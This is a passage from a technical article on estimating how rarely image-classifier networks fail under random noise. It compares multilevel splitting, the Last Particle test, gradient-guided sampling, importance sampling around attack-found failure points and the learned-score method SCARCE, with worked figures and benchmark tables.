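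Lowering the limit would be an odd remedy, because 10⁻⁵⁰ is already below the smallest nonzero failure probability possible with equally likely inputs. Five 32-bit numbers have at most 2¹⁶⁰, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸, combinations. If all of them were equally likely, a single failing input would have a probability of about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁹, which is 70 times the limit. Programs commonly generate random 32-bit numbers on a coarser grid of about 2²⁴ equally spaced values, which would raise the smallest nonzero failure probability to about 7.5 × 10⁻³⁷. The exact figure depends on how the program generates its inputs.

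A pass at this limit is therefore a claim that the network, as the computer runs it, has no failing input. The test can't support that claim, because the Poisson law behind it assumes continuous scores. The set of inputs above the level would become smaller than one point of the grid long before the chance of exceeding the level fell to 10⁻⁵⁰. After that, the algorithm could find no better input, and the count would rise only because the moves kept failing. If ERAN was right about the nine cases, using more moves or more particles would be a better response than lowering the limit.

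### Handwritten digits and photographs

Images have hundreds of pixels, so they have vastly more possible values than an input of five numbers, and even a tiny probability limit still corresponds to some possible inputs. Tit and colleagues tested four MNIST networks with uniform noise, two particles, 40 moves per replacement and a limit of 10⁻³⁵. They compared Last Particle with DeepPoly, a faster part of ERAN that can prove robustness but may fail to certify a robust image.

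| Noise size | DeepPoly certified | Last Particle passed | DeepPoly time | Last Particle time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 82% | 99% | 5.7 s | 1.04 s |
| 0.03 | 62% | 97% | 5.9 s | 1.03 s |
| 0.06 | 28% | 93% | 8.1 s | 1.00 s |
| 0.1 | 22% | 85% | 8.8 s | 0.96 s |

As in the earlier comparison of certificates with AMLS, the share of images with no failing input must lie between the two percentages. These bounds are 17 percentage points apart at size 0.015, which is quite informative, but 63 points apart at 0.1. The images in the gap may be robust even though DeepPoly cannot prove it, or they may have failures that are too rare for the test to reject or that the moves did not reach. Ten independent runs on the same image always agreed, but they would also agree if they all shared a weakness in the moves.

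Nobody will encounter a failure this rare by chance. A billion cameras taking 30 pictures a second since the Big Bang would have taken only about 10²⁸ pictures. A limit of 10⁻³⁵ therefore makes sense only as a substitute for zero, and two particles are enough for that purpose. The test is unreliable for images that fail only rarely, but this matters little if almost every image either fails fairly often or never fails.

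Tit and colleagues tested two networks on ImageNet, using 100 correctly classified images for each, a failure probability limit of 10⁻¹⁵, and 20 moves per replacement.

| Network | Noise size | Passed | Average calls per image | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 0.02 | 71% | 1,388 | 21 s |
| MobileNet | 0.03 | 64% | 1,274 | 19 s |
| MobileNet | 0.06 | 50% | 1,037 | 15 s |
| ResNet50 | 0.02 | 81% | 1,537 | 34 s |
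| ResNet50 | 0.03 | 71% | 1,434 | 31 s |
| ResNet50 | 0.06 | 59% | 1,160 | 26 s |

The average falls as the noise grows because the test stops early on images that fail. At α = 0.01, an image that passes takes 90 steps, or 1,800 calls. Simple Monte Carlo would need 4.6 × 10¹⁵ draws without a failure to support the same limit at 99% confidence.

These networks are the largest in the study and have the least evidence that the moves mixed. Each replacement had only 20 moves, half as many as on the much smaller MNIST images, and there was no verifier to compare with. The rejections are as reliable as before. The passes show that the algorithm did not reach a failure in 90 steps. Whether they also establish a failure probability below 10⁻¹⁵ depends on how well the moves mixed, which nobody checked.

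### How much computation the test saves

Tit and colleagues state that their method takes four orders of magnitude less computation than Webb and colleagues' method. They compare one step of each algorithm. Webb and colleagues typically move 1,000 particles 1,000 times each, which takes a million calls per level. Last Particle moves one particle about 50 times, so it makes 20,000 times fewer calls.

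A full run gives a smaller ratio because Last Particle needs more steps. At a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰, AMLS with ρ = 0.1 passes through ten levels and makes 10 million calls. The test with two particles and α = 0.01 makes at most 64 replacements, or 3,200 calls, which is fewer by a factor of about 3,100.

Most of the saving comes from using fewer moves and only testing whether the failure probability is below a limit, which is easier than estimating it. Under ideal conditions, the AMLS run estimates the probability with a relative error of 31%. To match that, Last Particle would need 257 particles and about 5,900 replacements, 92 times as many replacements as the test makes. Using 50 moves instead of 1,000 accounts for another factor of 20. The remaining factor of 1.7 comes from replacing one particle at a time, as described earlier.

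The factor of 92 is a fair saving for someone who only needs a yes or no and can accept many unnecessary rejections. An AMLS user could also get the factor of 20 by choosing 50 moves and the Gaussian conversion. For either method, that factor is a real saving only if 50 moves make a copied particle nearly independent of the original.

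## Moving the samples with gradients

A random move changes an image without regard to whether the change brings it closer to failure. Backpropagation, which computes derivatives during training, can also compute the gradient of the score with respect to the input. This gradient shows how to change the pixels to raise the score fastest. In 2023, Tit and colleagues used it to move the particles. On one MNIST image, they needed about ten moves per stage, while AMLS needed at least 500 per level.

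### Why random moves slow down

The Gaussian move described earlier, which statisticians call preconditioned Crank–Nicolson, becomes less effective as failures become rarer. In the linear example, with a step size of σ = 0.5, about 17% of proposals stayed above the one-in-100,000 level. For a failure probability of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶, which puts the boundary at u·x = 8.10, the acceptance rate drops to about 3%. Each proposal shrinks the old noise by about a tenth, which pulls a particle at the boundary back by 0.86, and then adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of only 0.45.

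A smaller step restores the acceptance rate but slows mixing. With σ = 0.27, the algorithm again accepts about 17% of proposals, but it needs about 380 proposals instead of 120 to reduce a particle's correlation with its starting noise to 0.1. *Gradient-free Importance Sampling Scheme for Efficient Reliability Estimation* (2025) describes the same weakness of this move when failures lie far in the tail of the input distribution.

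This calculation assumes a flat boundary, and proposals fail more often when the boundary is curved. If the region above a level is narrow in ten directions, and a step has a 50% chance of staying inside in each of them, only about one proposal in a thousand succeeds. An image has hundreds or thousands of directions in which the region could be narrow.

A Markov chain move uses the gradient only to propose a new position for a particle, then accepts or rejects the proposal so that the particles keep following the right distribution. Pushing every particle along the gradient without this accept-or-reject step would distort the distribution. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) gives a two-dimensional example in which such pushes collapse all the samples onto two lines. Correcting the distortion directly would require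 second derivatives, which take too much computation in high dimension.

### Replacing the levels with a slope

With a hard level, AMLS samples from the input distribution restricted to inputs above the level, and the density below it is zero. Within each region, the density doesn't depend on how close an input is to failure, so its gradient can't guide a gradient-based move towards failure.

Tit and colleagues therefore replaced the levels with a penalty that grows smoothly with the distance from failure. Let

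V(x) = max(0, −s(x)),

which is zero for a failing input and otherwise equals the amount by which the score falls short. Here x is the list of Gaussian numbers from which the algorithm generates the noise, and π₀ is their distribution. For each β ≥ 0, define a distribution with density

π_β(x) ∝ exp(−βV(x)) π₀(x).

At β = 0, π_β is the input distribution. As β grows, inputs far from failure become less likely, and in the limit only failures remain. In the linear example, u·x follows a normal curve below the failure boundary, centred on β instead of zero, so raising β moves the whole population towards failure.

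The algorithm raises β in stages.

1. Draw N particles from π₀ and set β to zero and the running estimate to one.
2. Choose the next value, β′, and give each particle the weight w = exp(−(β′ − β)V(x)).
3. Multiply the running estimate by the average weight.
4. Remove particles at random, so that those with low weights are less likely to survive, and replace them with copies of others.
5. Move every particle with Markov chain moves that preserve π_β′.
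6. Repeat from step 2 until a set share of the particles fail. Multiply the running estimate by the share that fail and return it.

Suppose three particles have scores of −3, −1 and 0.2, and β rises from 0 to 1. Their weights are 0.05, 0.37 and 1, so the running estimate becomes 0.47. AMLS would give each particle a weight of either zero or one.

To choose β′, the algorithm uses the effective sample size,

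ESS = (w₁ + … + w_N)² / (w₁² + … + w_N²),

which equals N if all the weights are the same and 1 if a single particle has all the weight. In the example it is 1.8 out of 3. The algorithm searches for the β′ that makes the effective sample size a fixed share of N. Tit and colleagues found that shares between 0.8 and 0.95 worked well, but they had no theory for choosing one and recommend tuning it for each type of network.

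The smooth method takes much smaller steps than AMLS, where a level with a survival fraction of 0.1 reduces the effective sample size to 0.1N. With a share of 0.85 and a flat boundary at 8.10, the smooth method needs about 20 stages to raise β to 8.1 and several more before half the particles fail, while AMLS needs 16 levels. With ideal moves, each smooth stage adds about 0.18/N to the relative variance, compared with 9/N for each AMLS level. The smooth method would therefore be far more precise for the same number of particles if its moves worked well.

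### Why the estimate is unbiased

Let Z_β be the average of exp(−βV(X)) over the input distribution. Z₀ is one, and as β grows Z_β falls towards the failure probability p, because only failing inputs keep their full weight. The ratio of two successive values is an average that the particles can estimate:

Z_β′ / Z_β = E_β[ exp(−(β′ − β)V(X)) ],

where E_β is the average over π_β. Multiplying the ratios for β₀ = 0 < β₁ < … < β_K gives Z at β_K, and multiplying that by the chance that a draw from the last distribution fails gives p.

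The product of the particles' averages is an unbiased estimate of p if the values of β are fixed in advance. The proof is by induction on the stages. It shows that, for any function t(x), the running estimate times the average of t over the current particles has expected value E[exp(−βV(X)) t(X)], where X is drawn from the input distribution. This is true at the start, when the particles are independent draws and β is zero. If each particle's expected number of copies is proportional to its weight, the formula still holds after weighting and copying, with β′ in place of β. Moves that preserve π_β′ then leave the expected value unchanged. At the end, if t is one for failures and zero otherwise, the formula gives p because V is zero for every failure.

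This argument does not require the moves to mix well. Moves that mix poorly increase the variance, and can do so to the point where almost every run gives an estimate that is far too low and a very rare run gives one that is enormously too high. The same is true of splitting with fixed levels.

In practice the algorithm uses the particles to choose β and the step sizes, which the proof does not allow for. A cautious user can run it once to find these settings, then run it again with the same settings and new particles.

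The paper's copying rule also doesn't quite meet the requirements of the proof. Each particle survives with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight, and copies of randomly chosen survivors replace the rest. (The text gives this as the probability of removal, but the pseudocode is correct.) With two particles of weights 1 and 0.5, the expected numbers of copies should be 1.33 and 0.67, but this rule gives 1.5 and 0.5. The discrepancy shrinks as the population grows, and choosing the replacements from all the particles in proportion to their weights removes it.

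### Langevin and Hamiltonian moves

Both moves treat the particle as a ball rolling over a landscape whose height is

U(x) = βV(x) + |x|²/2.

The first term is the penalty for being far from failure, and the second comes from the Gaussian distribution. A move gives the ball a random push P, drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, and follows its path in small steps of length h:

P½ = P − (h/2)∇U(x),

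x′ = x + hP½,

P′ = P½ − (h/2)∇U(x′).

For an input that has not yet failed, the force −∇U(x) equals −x + β∇s(x). The first term pulls the input back towards ordinary noise, and the second pushes it towards failure.

After the last step, the algorithm accepts the new position with probability min(1, e^(−ΔH)), where ΔH is the change in the total energy H = U(x) + |P|²/2. An exactly computed path would conserve energy, so the algorithm would always accept the new position. With finite steps, the energy drifts a little, and the rejections correct for that. A Langevin move takes one step before this decision, while a Hamiltonian move takes several.

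The linear example shows why these moves can work well. Below the failure boundary, the ball swings around the point βu like a pendulum. After a quarter of a full swing, its position depends only on the random push, so a single move gives a sample independent of the previous one. Papakonstantinou and Nikbakht (2020), in *Hamiltonian MCMC methods for estimating rare events probabilities in high-dimensional problems*, tune their steps so that about 65% of such distant proposals succeed. The drawbacks they name are that every step needs a gradient and that both the step length and the number of steps need careful tuning. Tit and colleagues adjust these settings for each particle during the run, favouring settings that move particles farthest.

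Sinha and colleagues had already combined the same exponential penalty with Hamiltonian moves to estimate how often simulated rockets and self-driving cars fail. They also trained a second network to reshape the space between stages. Without that network, their method had a lower error than adaptive multilevel splitting on four of six problems and a higher error on the other two. On a simple car-control task with a very irregular failure region, both methods mixed so badly that their relative mean squared errors, 0.54 for splitting and 0.39 for the gradient method, were higher than the 0.24 for simple Monte Carlo. These comparisons slightly favour the gradient method, because Sinha and colleagues counted a score and its gradient as one unit of computation.

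### The 2023 comparisons

Tit and colleagues counted each gradient as two network calls, to allow for the backward pass. They did not compare running times because their experiments ran on a mixture of graphics processors. They tested four methods:

- the smooth method with Hamiltonian moves,
- the smooth method with Langevin moves,
- the smooth method with random Gaussian moves, which shows what the gradient adds,
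- AMLS with a survival fraction of 0.1, using Webb and colleagues' own code.

The first test used the linear model, where the exact answer is known. Each method made 20 moves per stage or level, with populations of up to 1,024 particles and 200 runs at each size. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, the gradient methods had smaller errors at small budgets, but the difference disappeared with more calls. At 10⁻¹², they were clearly better at every budget. The smooth method with random moves did badly there, so the smooth penalty was not enough on its own.

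The next test used one image and a small MNIST network with two hidden layers of 200 units. At a noise size of 0.15, the reference failure probability was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶. AMLS with 20 moves per level underestimated this by many orders of magnitude. Its estimates rose with more moves, but matched the reference only at 500 or more. The Hamiltonian version needed about ten moves according to the paper's text, though the plotted results were already close with five, and its estimates varied much less between runs. At a noise size of 0.18, where failures are much more common, AMLS with few moves still underestimated the probability, but using random moves in the smooth method introduced little bias and mainly increased the variance.

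Langevin moves did slightly better than Hamiltonian ones for the same number of calls. This is odd, since a Langevin move is a Hamiltonian move with a single step, but Tit and colleagues suspect that their tuning of the number of steps was far from optimal. Langevin moves are also simpler, so they seem the better default.

The last tests used one ImageNet photograph for each of two networks.

| Network | Noise size | Reference probability | Gradient methods, 10 moves | AMLS |
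|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.13 | 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | Close to the reference | Too low, especially with few moves |
| ResNet18 | 0.01 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | Close to the reference | Zero, even with many moves and particles |

AMLS's estimates of zero on ResNet18 probably have little to do with its lack of gradients. The smooth method with random moves was accurate to within about an order of magnitude on the same photograph, with only ten moves per stage. A more likely cause is that AMLS worked directly on the uniform noise, while the other three methods used the conversion from Gaussian numbers. With about 150,000 pixel values, the best step for a random walk in a box is less than 0.003% of each pixel's range, according to the scaling given earlier.

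The comparison with AMLS therefore changes the levels, the gradient and the handling of the box all at once. Tit and colleagues did not test AMLS with hard levels and Gaussian moves, which would have shown how much of the improvement comes from the conversion alone. The comparison between random and gradient-guided moves within the smooth method is cleaner, and it shows that the gradient helps on the rarest failures.

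### Why AMLS looked accurate before

Webb and colleagues had found low bias with the same code. The settings explain most of the difference.

| | Webb and colleagues | Tit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Particles, MNIST | 10,000 | 32 to 1,024 with up to 100 moves; 8 or 16 with 200 or more |
| Moves per level, MNIST | 100 to 1,000 | 20 to 1,000 |
| Largest networks | DenseNet: 300 particles, up to 2,000 moves | MobileNetV2: 64 to 512 particles, 20 to 200 moves |
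| Independent check | Simple Monte Carlo, for the more common failures | None on real networks |

At a failure probability near 10⁻¹⁶, running AMLS with 10,000 particles and 1,000 moves each takes about 160 million network calls. The runs in the 2023 comparison used a few million at most. Webb and colleagues also reported that rarer failures and larger images need more moves, so the two sets of results are compatible. AMLS can be accurate on a small image network if it makes enough moves, but with only 20 or 50 its estimate can be off by ten orders of magnitude.

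The figure of 500 moves is less reliable than it looks, because those runs had only 8 or 16 particles. If one particle in 16 survives a level, AMLS records a share of 1/16, but the chance that a new random sample beats the best of 16 random scores is typically about 1/29. Even with ideal moves, this error would compound over the levels and make a typical estimate roughly 100 times too high. Poor mixing makes estimates too low, so the two errors may have partly cancelled. A larger population might need more than 500 moves to reach the same answer.

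The plots also exaggerate the bias of methods with a large spread, because they show the average of the logarithms of the estimates. Suppose a method is unbiased and the base-10 logarithms of its estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The average logarithm is then 1.15 below the logarithm of the true value, which looks like an estimate 14 times too small. Tit and colleagues attribute the low estimates to a heavy upper tail. A single run will usually give a low estimate, whether or not the method is biased.

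### Limits and later work

The evidence is weakest in its reference values for real networks. For the MNIST image at size 0.15, the reference came from 200 runs of the Hamiltonian method itself, with 4,096 particles and 200 moves per stage. If all of those runs missed a separate region of failures, the reference would be too low and the shorter runs would still agree with it. AMLS at 500 moves also agrees, which is somewhat reassuring, though the problem of the small populations limits how much.

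Simple Monte Carlo could have provided an independent check for one of the cases, size 0.18. The reference probability there is 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, so measuring it to within 10% would take about 600 million draws. At the speed Webb and colleagues reported for a similar network, this would take about two and a half minutes.

The method also requires a model with a useful gradient, which rules out random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers. Its guarantees apply only as the number of particles grows, so unlike the Last Particle test under ideal moves, it has no stated probability of error for a given run. Tit and colleagues note that the effective sample size relies on approximations that are hard to verify. They tested only two photographs, so the results are weak evidence of how often the method would fail across an ImageNet test set.

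In *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* (2024), Tit and Furon, two of the same researchers, use the gradient differently, running attacks to find a failing region and then sampling around it. They report accurate estimates on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the method depends on the attack succeeding and can't handle images as large as ImageNet's, so it doesn't replace the 2023 method for images of that size.

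Gradient-guided moves have not become the standard comparison either. *SCARCE* (2026), which presents a newer estimator, uses subset simulation with a survival fraction of 0.1 as its baseline on MNIST. It also uses a million simple Monte Carlo draws per image as an independent reference, but that many draws keep the relative error at or below 10% only for probabilities of 10⁻⁴ or more.

A method can also combine hard levels with gradients. *Stein Variational Rare Event Simulation* (2023) notes that Hamiltonian moves can improve subset simulation. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* keeps the levels of AMLS and uses Langevin moves on a language model's internal activations.

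## Importance sampling and learned levels as alternatives

Splitting moves its samples towards failure in stages. Importance sampling instead draws inputs from a distribution in which failures are common, then weights them to correct for the change. If one noisy image in a million fails under the real noise and half of noisy images fail under the new noise, the failures have an average weight of 1/500,000.

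Let p(x) be the density of the input distribution, q(x) the density that we actually sample from, and p alone the failure probability. The estimate from N independent draws is

p̂ = (1/N) Σ 1{s(xᵢ) ≥ 0} w(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

The ratio w(x) is the weight of the draw. The estimate is unbiased for any q that can produce every failing input, and its relative variance is

( E_q[ 1{s(X) ≥ 0} w(X)² ] / p² − 1 ) / N,

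where E_q is the average over draws from q. The best q is the input distribution restricted to failures, as *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) explains. Every draw from it fails and has a weight of exactly p, so the variance is zero. Unfortunately, we would need to know p to compute that weight. The particles that AMLS returns roughly follow this ideal distribution, but they can't be reweighted for the same reason. Practical methods use a density that we can write down, usually a Gaussian or a mixture of several.

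### One good direction and thousands of small errors

In the linear example, x is standard Gaussian noise and the image fails when u·x reaches τ. Suppose we move the centre of the noise from zero to a point v. The weight is then

w(x) = exp(−v·x + |v|²/2).

If v = τu, the centre lies on the failure boundary and half of the draws fail. The relative variance of a single draw is e^(τ²) Φ(−2τ)/Φ(−τ)² − 1, which is about 5.4 for a failure probability of 10⁻⁶. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 540 draws, compared with 3.2 million network calls for AMLS with 100 moves per level and 100 million for simple Monte Carlo. For a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁶, the same relative error takes about 960 draws. The number of pixels doesn't affect these counts, because q differs from the input distribution only along u.

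Suppose that v also contains an error r at right angles to u. The draws fail as often as before, but the average squared weight grows by a factor of exp(|r|²). An error of 0.1 in each coordinate matters little with six inputs, where the factor is 1.06. With the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, |r|² is about 31 and the factor is 2 × 10¹³. A 10% relative error would then take about 10¹⁶ draws, 100 million times as many as simple Monte Carlo. The estimate is still unbiased, but its average depends on very large weights that almost never occur. A typical run of 1,000 draws would give an answer more than a hundred times too low.

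Errors of this size arise easily when an algorithm learns v from samples. The cross-entropy method draws from the current q, keeps the highest-scoring tenth, fits a new Gaussian to those samples using their weights, and repeats until enough draws fail. If it keeps 100 samples, sampling noise alone causes an error of about 0.1 in each coordinate of the fitted mean. Fitting the covariance as well would require estimating 4.7 million numbers for a CIFAR-10 image. The method suits problems with a few inputs, but on images it needs either far more samples or a better way to find the direction.

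### The most probable failure point

The network's gradient can supply that direction. Gaussian density falls with distance from the centre, so the most probable failing input is simply the nearest one, measured in the Gaussian numbers that generate the noise. Engineers call it the most probable failure point, or design point. The first-order reliability method (FORM) replaces the failure boundary with its tangent plane at this point, which gives

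p ≈ Φ(−d),

where d is the distance to the point. This is the flat-boundary formula from earlier in standard units. A second-order version (SORM) also allows for curvature. Both need little computation once the point is known, but *Adaptive design of experiment via normalizing flows for failure probability estimation* (2023) notes that they may fail if the system is nonlinear or has several failure regions.

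Curvature matters more in high dimensions. Suppose the nearest failure to a CIFAR-10 image is at distance 5, so that FORM gives 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, and suppose the boundary curves away from the image, receding by 0.0005r² at a distance r along the tangent plane. This is negligible at one unit, but a typical noisy image lies about 55 units out, where the boundary has receded by 1.5. The true failure probability is about 3.3 × 10⁻¹¹, nearly 9,000 times lower than FORM's estimate. Importance sampling centred on the same point corrects this error. About 6% of its draws are still failures, and about 3,000 draws give a relative error of 10%.

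The attack-driven method of Tit and Furon uses an adversarial attack to find this point. Attacks suit this task because many already search for the smallest change that flips a label. *Statistical Reliability ML* (2024), a software package from the French defence and electronics company Thales, offers both attacks and a Newton search for finding the point, then computes either a FORM or an importance sampling estimate.

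Tit and Furon compared their method with FORM, SORM and cross-entropy importance sampling on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The examples above suggest that their method should have an advantage because its weights correct for curvature, which FORM ignores, and because the attack finds a direction without fitting thousands of coordinates to a few samples.

The method may fail on images as large as ImageNet's partly because the attack has to be very accurate in high dimension. If the boundary is flat at distance 5 and the attack stops at a failure 6 units away, the chosen centre is √(36 − 25), or about 3.3 units, to the side of the nearest failure. Spread over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet image, that is less than 0.01 per value, yet it makes the average squared weight 60,000 times larger. Computing the score's gradient at the point the attack found is a simple check, because at a true nearest failure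 on a smooth boundary the gradient points directly away from the clean image.

The nearest failure can also be a poor guide to where most failures lie, as with network B in the first section, whose failures filled a tiny corner of the noise box. *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (2026) tests for this by drawing noise around the attack's direction, with a parameter κ that sets how tightly the noise clusters there. If the network often fails at low κ, when the noise is almost uniform in direction, random noise could plausibly hit the weakness the attack found. Failures only at high κ mean that the attack found an isolated region. The same paper proposes an attack that searches for failures at low κ. When these lie in a different place from the failures that occur only at high κ, they seem the better centre for importance sampling.

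### Several failure regions

Sampling around a single centre can miss most of the failure probability. Suppose an attack finds a flat boundary at distance 5 but overlooks another at distance 4.5 in a perpendicular direction. The first region has a probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ and the second 3.4 × 10⁻⁶. A run of 1,000 draws centred on the first has only a 0.3% chance of hitting the second, so its estimate will usually be about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. This is 13 times too low, yet the scatter of the weights suggests an error of only 8%. The estimator is still unbiased, but this does not make a single run reliable. Arief, Cen and colleagues, who work on autonomous vehicles, warn that rare failures can lead to serious underestimates of risk that are hard to detect.

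The usual remedy is to find a set of dominating points and sample from a mixture with one Gaussian centred on each. For Gaussian noise, each point defines a plane that passes through it at right angles to the line from the clean image. The points form a dominating set if every failing input lies on or beyond at least one of these planes, and if removing any point would make this false. With the full set, the number of samples needed for a given relative error grows slowly as failures become rarer.

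Finding the full set may be impossible for a neural network, but Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* that it is often unnecessary. In one of their examples, a single Gaussian number counts as a failure if it is above one threshold or below another that is twice as far from zero. If the thresholds are 5 and −10 and the sampling is centred on 5, about 570 draws are enough for the usual 10% accuracy, even though the relative variance of one draw is about 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which would suggest 10¹⁹ draws or more. Almost all of that variance comes from draws below −10, and each draw has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁵¹ of landing there, so no practical run will include one. The neglected region holds only 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ of the failure probability.

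Bai and colleagues therefore judge an estimator by its chance of being close to the truth after a realistic number of draws, rather than by its variance. They prove that, as failures become ever rarer, an estimator needs only the most significant dominating points to meet this standard. With Gaussian noise, these are the nearest ones.

They tested the idea on an MNIST classifier with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 20 ReLUs, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation between 0.1 and 0.2 to one correctly classified image. A search based on mixed integer programming, which solves exactly for the nearest failure not yet covered, took a week to find the first 100 dominating points, and the full number may be much larger. They then drew 100,000 samples from mixtures that used between 1 and 41 of these points. The estimates barely changed with the number of points, and they matched estimates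 from 10 million simple Monte Carlo draws wherever failures were common enough to appear in those draws.

Extra points even tended to widen the confidence intervals. This also happened in a ten-dimensional random-walk problem where all ten dominating points were known. The estimate was (9.15 ± 0.52) × 10⁻⁸ with one point and (9.23 ± 1.12) × 10⁻⁸ with all ten. The ten-point mixture draws mostly from regions that contribute little.

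One point may not be enough for every image. The theorem applies as the noise shrinks, and at a fixed noise size a second point that is almost as close can matter. If two separate regions begin at distances 5 and 5.1, leaving out the second lowers the estimate by 37%. Halving the noise reduces this loss to 12%. Many more distant regions can also add up to a large probability. A hundred separate regions at distance 5.5 would together hold almost seven times as much probability as one at distance 5. On the MNIST image, many of the dominating points probably lie in similar directions, so that draws centred on one also reach the others, but this may not hold for a larger network. Bai and colleagues recommend the older variance criterion as safer whenever it is feasible to find all the points.

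### Searching for several regions at once

More recent methods try to track several failure regions during the search. In *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, Helal and Elvira (2025) present an iterative algorithm that combines importance sampling with the levels of subset simulation. They criticise an earlier combination that moved a single Gaussian to the best sample found so far, because it could settle on one failure region and miss the others.

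1. Draw samples from a set of Gaussians with different centres.
2. Use the samples' scores to set the next level closer to failure.
3. Update each Gaussian with the cross-entropy method, using the samples that reached the level.
4. Save all the samples, so that the final estimate can reuse them.

The denominator of each importance weight is the average density of all the Gaussians, so a sample drawn from one Gaussian doesn't receive an enormous weight when it lands in a region covered by another. Helal and Elvira report lower errors and less computation than competing methods on a set of engineering benchmarks. However, they count anything above about 20 dimensions as high, and an MNIST image has 784. The algorithm shrinks its covariance estimates to cope with high dimension, but it still has to learn the Gaussians' centres from samples.

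*Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) trains a Gaussian process, a fast statistical approximation of the real system, and uses it to estimate the ideal sampling distribution. This makes sense when each evaluation requires a long engineering simulation, but a classifier is already quick to evaluate. Helal and Elvira also note that such approximations may need extensive training data in high dimensions.

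A third approach produces a certified bound on the failure probability instead of an estimate. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black Box Systems* trains a neural network to recognise the failure set of a system whose workings are unknown, then places dominating points on the learned set to obtain the bound. Arief and colleagues object that an upper bound of this kind holds only under certain conditions, which limits its practical use.

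### Levels from a learned score

*SCARCE*, from June 2026, returns to splitting but replaces the score. An encoder network turns each input into an embedding, a short list of numbers. The embeddings of failures should lie in a different region from those of normal inputs. A formula called a ruler measures how close an embedding is to the failures, for example by its distance from their centre. The algorithm sets its levels on the ruler's values, usually keeping a tenth of the samples at each level, and moves the samples with a Markov chain as before.

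The MNIST experiment used a million noisy copies of each image both as the reference and as the source of training data. Wang, Dong and colleagues, who developed the method, trained an encoder and screened the rulers on 50 images whose label changed under noise. They tested the best five rulers on 100 other images. The baseline, subset simulation, used a number of Markov chain moves chosen by grid search. The team converted the running times to a common machine.

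| | SCARCE, five rulers | Subset simulation | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean failure probability | 4.02 to 4.03 × 10⁻³ | 9.64 × 10⁻³ | 4.03 × 10⁻³ |
| Mean absolute error | 1.1 to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.7 × 10⁻³ | – |
| Network calls | 661,000 to 715,000 | 447,000 | 1 million per image |
| Running time | 428 to 463 s | 289 s | – |
| False positives among 100 images | 20 to 37 | 70 | – |

SCARCE's error was about 400 to 500 times smaller than the baseline's, though it took 50% longer to run. However, we can't learn much about AMLS with the logit score from this comparison. Wang and colleagues attribute the baseline's false positives to a badly set threshold that counted inputs as failures too early. AMLS can't make this mistake because it ends at a score of zero, and every particle that reaches zero is misclassified.

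These failures were also not rare. For an image that fails on 0.4% of noisy copies, simple Monte Carlo reaches a 10% relative error with about 25,000 draws. If failures were spread evenly over the 100 images, the reference could not confirm an error as small as the one reported for SCARCE, because a million draws would have a typical error of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per image, three to four times the reported difference. The reported agreement makes sense if the estimates were not independent of the reference draws, or if a few images supplied most of the failures, in which case those images failed on several percent of their copies. The reference also cannot establish that every false positive is false, because a million draws without a failure only show that the probability is below about 3 × 10⁻⁶.

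The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its estimate never exceeds the true failure probability by more than a factor of 1/δ, even if the user stops early. At δ = 0.05, this factor is 20. The proof assumes that no level's recorded share is too high on average, which holds if the Markov chains have reached the right distribution. The guarantee gives a lower bound on the failure probability, but a safety case usually needs an upper bound.

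Learned levels are most useful where nobody can write down a score, and Wang and colleagues also apply them to language models. An image classifier already has logits that can serve as a score. Learning the levels also requires some labelled failures to start with, and if the failure probability is 10⁻⁹, a million random copies would almost certainly contain none.

### Choosing between the methods

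When the image is small and the network is easy to attack, importance sampling around the nearest failures can need thousands of times fewer network calls than splitting. It is also the method most likely to miss a failure region without any sign that it has done so. Splitting starts from the whole input distribution, so it has some chance of following several regions at once. For ImageNet-sized photographs, the gradient-guided splitting of Tit and colleagues is better supported, although the evidence comes from only two images. Running both kinds of method is a useful check because they fail for different reasons.

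The table shows how computation grows for a fixed relative error, or for a fixed number of particles for the Last Particle test. It assumes a flat boundary for the methods that use gradients or failure points, and ideal moves for those that use Markov chains.

| Method | Access needed | Input size | Growth in computation as p shrinks | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Monte Carlo | Labels | Any | 1/p | Exact confidence interval |
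| AMLS with random moves | Logits | Worked on CIFAR images; too low on two ImageNet photographs | log²(1/p) | Known error if moves are ideal |
| Last Particle test | Logits | Ran on ImageNet, without an independent check | log(1/p) | Stated chance of a wrong pass if moves are ideal |
| Gradient-guided splitting | Gradients | Worked on two ImageNet photographs | log(1/p) | Correct as the number of particles grows |
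| FORM | Gradients or an attack | Any, but curvature matters more in high dimension | Almost none | None |
| Importance sampling around an attack's failure point | Gradients or an attack | MNIST and CIFAR-10; fails at ImageNet size | √log(1/p), plus the attack | Unbiased, but usually too low if it misses a region |
| Importance sampling around many dominating points | All the network's weights | One MNIST image, small network | Slow, plus a search that can take weeks | Efficient if the search finds every point |
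| SCARCE | Embeddings and labelled failures | MNIST | log²(1/p), plus training | Limits overestimates only |

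## How the estimates go wrong and how to notice

The error formula for AMLS assumes ideal moves, which are not available for any real classifier. A run can end normally and return a plausible estimate that is wrong by orders of magnitude. Most causes of such errors show up in the run's log, but a missed failure region may not.

### Which versions are unbiased

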